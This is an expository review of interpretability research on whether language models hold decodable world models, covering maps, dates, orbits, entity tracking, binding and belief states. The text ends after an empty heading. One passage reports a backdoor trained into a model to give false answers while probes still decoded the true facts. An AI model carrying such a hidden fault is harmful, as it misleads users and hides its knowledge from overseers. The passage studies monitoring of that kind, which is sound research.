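Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran about 89,000 place names and a total of about 97,000 names of people, titles of creative works and headlines through the models, and kept the activations for the last token of each. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and, for everything else, a date such as the year a historical figure died.

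R² measures the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. On the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for the dates of headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Much of this information is in the spelling of the names. A name ending in "-grad", for example, probably belongs to a place in Eastern Europe. Garg measured how well a readout performs from spelling alone, giving it only the counts of each two- to four-character sequence in a name. The table uses that readout's score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling.

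| Places | Spelling floor | Probe, smallest Llama-2 | Probe, largest Llama-2 | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% to 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% to 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% to 4% |

For New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number, the probes do no better than spelling. The largest model's score falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. For the world, the probes clearly find something that spelling doesn't provide, but the exact share is uncertain. A readout that better recognised the language of a name would raise the floor, whereas a realistic ceiling would be below 1 because some names belong to several places.

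Word co-occurrence is another possible shortcut besides spelling. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map, and they suggest that the geography in Llama-2 may already have been in the data. This would make the map less surprising, but the network would still have had to store it, because it receives one name at a time when the probes read it, not word counts.

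### Leaving out a whole country

A probe can also produce a map that the network doesn't represent. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in. During training, the probe could learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre and assign those coordinates to every place in the country. Its R² would be high, but all the geometry would come from the probe.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on places from all but one country, then decoded the locations of places in that country. For each place, they calculated the percentage of other places whose decoded positions were closer to its true location than its own was. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the figure was 7% when the probe's training data included other places in the same country, and 16% when it did not. In New York City, leaving out a borough raised the figure from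 26% to 43%, which is close to chance.

The probes usually placed the country missing from their training data in the right direction, but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark think that the network arranges places in its own coordinates and that the probes memorise how to convert these to latitude and longitude. They call the evidence weak, because features for regions larger than a country could produce the same result. Spelling could also help, because a probe trained without Austria is still trained on German place names, which look similar to Austrian ones.

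Probes for dates did better on the equivalent test. Leaving a whole century out of the training data raised the error for years of death only from 11.5% to 11.9%. But most centuries lie between two others that are in the training data, and the probe has to predict only one number.

### Do the places fit on one map?

Joint consistency is harder to test for places than for the squares of a board. A probe that returns a latitude and a longitude for each city always produces a possible map, though the cities may be in the wrong places, because the distances and directions between any points on a globe are consistent with one another.

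A constraint can fail only if researchers decode the relations between places separately. Suppose a distance probe puts Paris 880 km from Berlin, Berlin 520 km from Warsaw, and Paris 1,600 km from Warsaw. No map fits these values, because the route through Berlin is only 1,400 km. Directions add constraints too. If Berlin is east of Paris and Warsaw is east of Berlin, Warsaw must be east of Paris.

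In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) checked, without using a probe, whether the distances between different countries' activations followed the same order as the real distances. They tested two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, which means that for a given country, the activation distances correctly identify the nearer of two others about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Activations also reflect many other things about a country, so this weak match doesn't rule out an internal map. It does show that any such map occupies only part of the activations, which a probe has to find.

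The shape of the map also depended on how the probe was trained, so visible borders are partly a product of the probe. Penalising errors in latitude and longitude made the decoded cities of China and Japan overlap. Penalising distance on the globe instead separated the two countries and made the outlines of China and the United States faintly visible.

Chen and colleagues also edited the activations for city names. The models became better at naming a city's country when the edit moved its decoded position closer to the true one, and worse when it moved the position away, so the decoded position affects the output. But the helpful edits used the true coordinates, so part of the improvement may come from information the researchers added. A more informative test would move Lyon to Poland on the decoded map and check whether the model's answers about its country, neighbouring cities and local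 language all change together.

A model may also hold accurate values but fail to combine them. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight open chat models on questions about 289 cities in 37 time zones. Most did well when a question involved only time, but poorly when they had to connect time with geography. These models are well behind current ones.

### Near-perfect orbits

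Physics provides stricter constraints, because one law can link several quantities. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Predicting an orbit doesn't require this law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

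In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values.

The network's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, but a high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. According to the error figures in the paper, repeating a planet's last position already accounts for about 99.8% of the variation around the average position on its orbit. The network's mean squared error is still about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

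### What the network assumes when it learns something new

To find out whether the network relies on Newton's quantities, Vafa and colleagues used the method behind their Othello test with random labels, which they call an inductive-bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. It has four steps:

1. Choose a description of the state. For orbits, this consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
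2. Make a dataset of 100 examples in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these examples (fine-tuning), and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

A few examples leave many ways to fill in the remaining outputs, so the network's choices reveal which inputs it treats as alike. If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the similarity of two inputs is

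I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

This measure should be close to zero for similar states and clearly negative for different ones. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

The grouping by legal next moves found in Othello also appeared in a simpler task, in which a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay. The three inner positions allow the same moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.63 at separating positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 at separating positions with different ones. In Othello, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. Grouping by legal moves can't directly explain the orbit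 results, because no next position is illegal in that task.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict forces. For planets in our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest badly. They then used about 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data, to the network's predictions. Five random samples gave five formulas:

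| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out distance. The search could find the right answer, since it recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

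Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think the varying formulas are good evidence against one shared law, but not evidence for five separate ones. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems, and the network gives the same answer to an input whichever sample contains it. The variation suggests instead that no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search settles on whichever formula suits the points in each sample.

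The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass, m₁, directly. The network could hardly infer m₁ from the positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test system, but it still had to work out the scale from them. In another version, the two bodies had similar masses, which can be inferred from their motion. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was wrong, but it did make the force weaker at greater distances.

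Missing masses can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network only had to predict forces that point towards the Sun and weaken with distance.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. They tested both methods on systems unlike those in training.

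| Method | Correlation with the true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers and made speed and distance harder to decode from them. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

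Internò and colleagues partly blame narrow fine-tuning data in which every star has the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not to the five formulas, because the stars in those simulations ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun.

Their evidence that the decoded force follows Newton's law is also weak. Any quantity that falls with distance will correlate with the force, and an average error of about 25% is consistent with many formulas. When they applied symbolic regression to the probe's outputs, the best formula was a 1/r² term plus a sine expression, not m₁m₂/r². A simpler candidate from the same search was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance.

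Another of their results would benefit from a baseline. They trained networks on simulations of turbulent gas and recovered the formula E ≈ 1.48P for its internal energy, close to the true E = 1.5P. But the pressure P is one of the network's inputs, so the probe could succeed even if the network simply kept that input.

Both orbit studies can be right, because the network may contain information about force without using it for a new task, as with the Othello board. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the probe on the unchanged network had an error of 140%, while full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The network had predicted the explosion poorly, so it probably learned the new task during fine-tuning.

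### Retraining with two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the original training setup. The network treats each of the 7,000 coordinate values as a separate symbol and has to learn which values are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear readout of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances, let alone forces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicts orbits accurately, which requires precise positions somewhere in its computation.

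They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough in principle, because for short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM (rₜ / |rₜ|³) Δt²

Here rₜ is the planet's position at step t, measured from the star, and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to compute the gravity term or something equivalent.

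In a network given two positions, linear probes decoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. In a network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because it could average out noise over many positions.

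This shows that a standard transformer can represent gravitational force without any built-in physics beyond the limit on its memory. But the problem was easier than the original one because GM was the same for every orbit. The force therefore depended only on position, and the network never had to learn how force changes with mass.

The Keplerian network also offers a simple joint check. An ellipse has a long half-axis a, a short half-axis b and an eccentricity e, which measures how stretched it is. They satisfy

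b = a √(1 − e²)

An ellipse's semi-major axis a, semi-minor axis b and eccentricity e satisfy e = √(1 − b²/a²), so if the probes give a = 1 and b = 0.8, e must be 0.6. Liu and colleagues decoded both axes and a vector whose length gives e, but they scored each quantity separately. Researchers could check whether the decoded values satisfy this equation and stay constant along an orbit, without knowing the true ellipse. For the Newtonian network, they could check whether the magnitude of the decoded force multiplied by r², where r is the distance from the central body, stays constant along the orbit, as it should.

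### Accurate positions and conserved quantities

A planet's angular momentum, proportional to x·v_y − y·v_x for position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y), stays constant throughout its orbit. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to generated orbits. They kept the original format of rounded coordinates, changed the training in several ways, and had each network continue 16 orbits for 128 steps.

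Some of the networks also learned to predict angular momentum during training, and others used positions relative to the star. A "pairwise" component estimated each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the other bodies. A temporal objective trained the network to predict how its activations for a body change as the body moves.

| Training | Mean squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
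|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary, plus angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, plus temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Relative positions, plus pairwise component | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Relative positions, plus both | 0.14 | 0.53 |

An astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which varied widely. Training on angular momentum reduced both the position error and the drift. The pairwise component cut the position error by more than two thirds but increased the drift, so the network with the most accurate positions was not the one that followed the conservation law most closely.

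Rounding may explain part of the drift. Neighbouring rounded coordinate values are about 0.014 AU apart. With typical masses in this study, a planet 1 AU from its star moves less than that distance in the shorter of the two time steps, so velocities calculated from rounded positions are very noisy.

The changes also partly helped with force. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the average agreement in direction rose from 0.34 for ordinary prediction to 0.54 for relative positions with the temporal objective (1 means identical directions). When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These force results come from a single training run.

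Position error and drift can rank the same two networks differently. Suppose one network generates a circular orbit in which the planet takes 2% too long to go round. The planet's angular momentum never changes, and the orbit obeys Newton's law for a star about 4% lighter. After 25 orbits, however, the planet is on the opposite side of the star from where it should be. Suppose another network adds a small random error to every true position. Its predicted positions stay close to the real planet, but no law of gravity could produce such a jagged path. The slow orbit is like the Othello board with a misread move, which was legal despite having four wrong squares, and the jagged path is like the impossible board with only one wrong square.

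## Entities in text: who holds what, and where things are

Each fact in a simple story is either true or false, unlike a coordinate or a force, so one error can make the whole description impossible.

### A story as a table of facts

Take a story with two objects and three containers. Each sentence changes a table of facts:

| Sentence | Box | Drawer | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the box and the coin is in the drawer. | key | coin | empty |
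| Ruth moves the key to the bag. | empty | coin | key |
| Ruth moves the coin to the box. | coin | empty | key |

A reader has to infer that the box becomes empty, because no sentence mentions it. The inference relies on a few rules: each object is in one place, a moved object leaves its old place, an object that nobody moves stays where it is, and an empty container holds nothing.

Suppose researchers use nine probes, six for statements such as "the box contains the key" and three for statements such as "the box is empty". After the second sentence of the text, which moves the key out of the box, eight probes are right, but one still labels "the box contains the key" as true. The decoded table is impossible because it puts the key in two places and makes the box both empty and occupied. If all nine probes instead matched the state after the first sentence, only five would be right, but the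 table would be possible.

### Beakers and text adventures

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas published the first result of this kind in 2021, a year before Othello-GPT, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. The beaker experiment described earlier used the Alchemy dataset, and the text adventures came from TextWorld, a program that generates rooms full of objects for a player to explore. The researchers trained T5 and BART further on each dataset, then trained linear probes on the models' activations.

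In TextWorld, the probes on T5 labelled every fact correctly for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and for 53.8% of whole scenes. Much of this accuracy came from T5's original training on general text. The best model without such training got only 14.4% of whole scenes right, whereas T5 without further training on adventures got 38.9% right.

In Alchemy, the activations for the words that first describe a beaker encode its final contents. This is possible because T5 and BART process their input in both directions, so the activations for "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect a later instruction to drain it. Probes that used the description of a different beaker did barely better than guessing the most common final contents. In TextWorld, using mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

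The Alchemy probe picks one set of contents per beaker, so it can't give contradictory contents for a single beaker. The contents it picks for different beakers can still be impossible in combination. Draining, pouring and mixing never add liquid, so a decoded state is impossible if it contains more liquid in total than the beakers held at the start. The TextWorld probe labels each statement separately, which allows contradictions like the one about the key.

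To test whether the models use this information, the researchers wrote two texts with the same initial beakers, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. In the first text's activations, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the ones from the other text. The result matched no real text but should represent two empty beakers. With these activations, 75.4% of T5's continuations were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

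The edit clearly changes what the models write, but this effect requires only that they keep a separate record for each beaker. After the edit, 86.8% of T5's continuations were compatible with an empty first beaker and 84.5% with an empty second one. If the two were independent, about 73% would be compatible with both, which is close to the observed percentage.

A later study, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), added the true state to Alchemy training texts. This improved prediction of both the state and the text, so ordinary training had left useful information about the state unused.

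### Binding names to attributes

Using a separate probe for every possible fact is impractical because the number of combinations of names and attributes grows quickly. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead decoded words separately and then worked out which belong together. It used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2, and texts that each contained six facts: the country, job and favourite food of two people.

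Take "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." One set of probes finds the names and another finds the jobs. To pair them, the method relies on an earlier finding that the activations for each word are roughly a sum of two parts:

activations = word part + binding part

The word part differs between "nurse" and "physicist". The binding part links a word to its partner, so "nurse" matches "Greg" more closely than it matches "Laura". For each job the probes find, the method picks the name that matches best and outputs a fact such as "Greg works as a nurse".

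The researchers found the directions that hold the binding parts as follows:

1. Take a text about two people and their countries. Shift the activations so that both people have the same binding part, halfway between the original two. The model can then only guess who lives where.
2. Shift one name's activations in a direction x and its country's in a direction y. Shift the other pair the opposite way.
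3. Ask where each person lives, and let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answers. F is 0.5 when the model guesses, and rises when x and y restore the link.
4. Calculate how x and y jointly affect F, using the matrix of second derivatives H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF. Keep its 50 strongest directions out of 5,120.

Exchanging two names' activations along these directions made the model exchange their countries in its answers. The model therefore uses the binding information.

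The method assigns each mention of a job to exactly one name, but it doesn't require each person to have exactly one job. A single binding error can therefore leave Greg with two jobs and Laura with none, which breaks the rules of this small world. If two errors swap their jobs, the resulting description follows the rules but is false.

The table shows how often all six facts were right. The last two columns are for the same texts with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front.

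| Text | Probes | Model's answers | Probes, misleading instruction | Model's answers, misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on the templates. The drop on short stories probably comes more from errors in recognising words than from errors in binding them. The probes for names, countries, jobs and foods found exactly the right words in 99%, 92%, 88% and 85% of stories, respectively. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, which accounts for most of the fall to 55%.

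The decoded sets with errors were usually close to the true sets. The study also measured the overlap between decoded and true sets as the number of facts they shared divided by the number of distinct facts in the two combined. This overlap averaged 0.90 for short stories, which implies about 0.78 for the sets with errors. One missing fact gives 0.83, one fact attached to the wrong person gives 0.71, and an exchange of two jobs gives 0.50. Clean exchanges, the errors that leave the description possible, therefore can't have been typical.

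### Correct facts and wrong answers

The misleading instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the decoded facts. This is not very surprising, since a model needs to represent the right answer to avoid it reliably. For a stronger test, Feng and colleagues used a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker trains into a model. They trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then contained no correct facts, but the overlap between decoded and true facts fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

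In a third test, the texts gave the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the decoded bindings were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, although the bindings were less biased than the answers. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect how the model links the facts as well as how it answers.

A rule that attaches each attribute to the nearest preceding name would also work on the templates, and a misleading instruction wouldn't affect it, so the probes' stability alone is weak evidence that the model has a correct description. The exchange of binding parts is better evidence. The method also grouped the words correctly in sentences such as "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where the nearest-name rule fails. But with three people it didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and none of the facts changed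 during a text.

An error can arise as late as the final choice between two answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter language model whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. It answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid. Linear probes identified the correct verdict with a score of 0.96. The model's output scores also tended to favour "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, but a general bias towards "yes" hid this difference in its answers.

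### Looking up one box without a full table

When a text describes objects moving, a model could update its record of where everything is after each sentence, or it could collect only the relevant facts when it reaches a question. Researchers often study this with a task that describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes to them. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separately scores the boxes whose contents never change, because a model can answer correctly about those by copying the initial description.

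Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B do this task. They trained one set of probes to predict which box holds each object, and another to predict whether each object is in the box the question names. Both sets used the last word before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama (chance is about 12%). The second set was right almost 90% of the time (chance is about 50%).

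They conclude that the models don't keep a table of all the boxes. A failed linear probe is weak evidence by itself, as the black and white labels in Othello showed, but the researchers also failed to decode the updated contents of the affected boxes from the sentences that changed them. The result is compatible with the beaker study, where the activations for each beaker's description held the information about that beaker, and the models could revise them using later instructions. CodeLlama and Llama process text only from left to right, so they can't revise earlier activations in this way.

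If the models never represent the whole table at once, researchers have to assemble it from answers about different boxes. These answers can conflict, and the models' method for removing objects shows how. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mark the jar as removed, mostly regardless of the box. This makes the jar less likely to appear in an answer about any box. In the original task, each object exists only once and every removal names the right box, so this shortcut never causes an error. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new kinds of story, and tested 300 stories of each kind.

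| Story | Object wrongly missing, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly missing, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two kinds of story, so the mark causes many of those failures. In the third kind, erasing it brought the object back in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two events right.

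These errors would pass a simple consistency check. A table that omits the hat doesn't put any object in two places, but it is unreachable because nobody took the hat out of Box 3. To detect the error, a check would have to count the objects and compare the total with what the story added and removed.

### Combining rearrangements in parallel

In some tasks, the text gives only a series of rearrangements, such as "swap the first and third objects". Every step can affect where an object ends up, so these tasks can't be solved by finding the sentence that mentions the object. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of up to 100.

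The models could in principle apply one rearrangement per layer, but found a faster way. Writing a₀ for the first rearrangement, a₁ for the second and so on, the grouping doesn't affect the result:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

One layer can therefore combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The researchers call this the associative algorithm. Until the last combination, the activations represent rearrangements rather than the current order, so a probe for the current order would fail even though the computation is exact.

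Other models used parity as a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of the total rules out half of the possible orders. The models computed parity early, then used a similar grouping method to choose among the remaining orders.

To identify the algorithms, the researchers ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, then copied activations from one run into the other. They also trained probes at each layer. The results of both tests matched one of the two algorithms, and neither test showed evidence of step-by-step simulation. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned.

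The two methods also make different errors. On sequences longer than those in training, models with the parity shortcut could output a wrong order with the right parity, meaning that it takes an odd number of swaps to reach if the true order does, and an even number otherwise. The models output a complete order as one symbol, so they can never put two objects in one place. Parity is therefore a more informative check here than basic consistency. Models that used only the associative algorithm lost accuracy on order and parity at the same length, but they usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-shortcut models did.

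These experiments show that a transformer can track changing states in parallel without a collection of unreliable rules, but not that language models use this method on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need for it because each sentence in the boxes task names the object it affects.

### Short stories for people and models

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used more natural stories and compared models with people. In a typical story, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

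Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one test they had to give an object's final location, and in the other they chose from the answers offered. For language models, the second test compared the probabilities of two continuations, one where Lila picks up the object from the right place and one where she picks it up from the wrong place.

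People were right 75.3% of the time when they had to supply the location and 79.3% when they chose between answers. In the first test, their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the easiest level to 65.0% at the fourth, the hardest they tried. In the continuation test, the Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models don't rely on knowing where objects usually belong.

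However, a model could get this result without a table of facts. In every example question that the paper prints, the answer is the destination in the last sentence that moves the object. A model can find that sentence and ignore everything else, much as CodeLlama seems to do with boxes. Some examples of the continuation test are even easier, because the wrong continuation names a container that the story never mentioned, so a model that prefers repeated words would favour the right one. Invented object names don't control for this, since the containers keep their ordinary names.

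A stricter test would ask about every object and container in the same story and check whether all the answers can be true at once. It could also include events that move an object without naming it, such as Lila carrying the bag that holds the object to another room.

### Layouts learned from the prompt

A model can also represent a layout without being able to use it for a new task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to positions on a line or grid, then gave models a long series of words from neighbouring positions. As the series went on, the distances between the words' activations increasingly matched the distances on the hidden layout.

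The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to another word. The models with public weights, three versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, did poorly, reaching about 40% at best on a 4×4 grid. For a rule that moves only one place, guessing any word that had appeared next to the given word would score about 33%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so they could often learn the rule itself.

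Lepori and colleagues call these representations "inert", meaning that researchers can read them but the model can't use them. They found that when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule, the words' activations matched the layout less well than before. The more specific problem may therefore be that the model fails to carry the layout over to where it needs it.

The model may also have had less of a map than the distances suggest. Words that are neighbours on the layout often appear next to each other in the prompt. If each word's activations include some information about the previous word, neighbours' activations will become similar even if the model has not worked out a grid.

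The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which can reason in writing before they answer. Some did well on lines, but all failed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when they received the coordinates directly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The activations of the four tested models are not public, so the researchers could not tell whether the models failed to infer the grid or inferred it but failed to use it.

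### Contradictions between decoded facts

Counts of contradictions between decoded facts about entities are hard to find, but *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) comes close. It checks whether the probabilities that language models give to related statements obey logical rules, including negation and mutual exclusivity. The same kind of test could detect a model that gives high probability both to the key being in the box and to it being in the drawer. But the test uses the model's output, so it can't determine whether the contradiction was already in the activations.

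*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) decodes the complete state after every sentence of a story, as a joint check requires. It also distinguishes decoders that use one sentence's activations from decoders that combine activations from several sentences. The second kind, like a strong nonlinear probe, could themselves infer that the box must be empty.

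## Belief states: decoded probabilities checked against Bayes' rule

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but other sequences are consistent with more than one situation. The bets in a poker game, for example, don't determine which cards the players hold. The best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each possibility, and researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

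Research on language models also uses "belief" for what a character in a story thinks is true, such as that the milk is still in the jug. A belief state is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to something hidden, whereas a character's belief is a fact about the story, which the text often fully determines.

### One update with three hidden states

A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. A common test case, Mess3, has three states, each paired with one of the symbols A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its paired symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

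Let η be the belief state, written as a row of three probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, moves to state j and emits the letter x. After the letter x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Before the first letter, each state has probability 1/3. If that letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next letter is B:

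| State (own letter) | Belief after A | After the possible move | Chance of emitting B | Product | Belief after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.0579 | 0.355 |
| 2 (B) | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.0967 | 0.593 |
| 3 (C) | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.0085 | 0.052 |

The products add up to 0.163, the probability of seeing B after A. Dividing each product by this total gives the last column.

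A decoded belief state must be well formed, meaning that no probability is negative and the probabilities sum to one. It must also be reachable, meaning that it follows from the previous belief state and the new letter by Bayes' rule. A probability of 0.995 for state 1 is well formed but unreachable in this process, because even an observer who was certain of state 1 and then saw another A would assign state 1 a probability of only 0.990.

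The sum of the decoded probabilities usually provides no evidence about the network. Researchers mostly decode belief states by ordinary linear regression with a constant term. Because the correct probabilities always sum to one, the fitted values do too, even if the activations are random. Only negative values and updates that violate Bayes' rule can reveal a fault.

### A fractal in the activations

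In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on this version of Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from its final activations (64 numbers per letter) to the correct belief states.

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The reachable belief states of Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The decoded points matched this pattern closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

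The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The centre is a well-formed belief state, so these readouts would always pass the first two checks, but they would fail the third because they never change after a new letter.

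When the errors in decoded belief states are as small as 0.02, most successive states must come close to obeying Bayes' rule. As with the taxi's positions, this consistency follows from the accuracy of the decoded states, so it adds little evidence beyond that accuracy. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network itself performs Bayesian updates.

Mess3 is also a weak test because a linear formula turns the correct probabilities for the next letter into the belief state. Any network that predicts Mess3 well therefore has the fractal in its output, however it works internally. Li and colleagues would not call such a world model "emergent", since a simple function recovers it from the output.

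### Different belief states, same prediction

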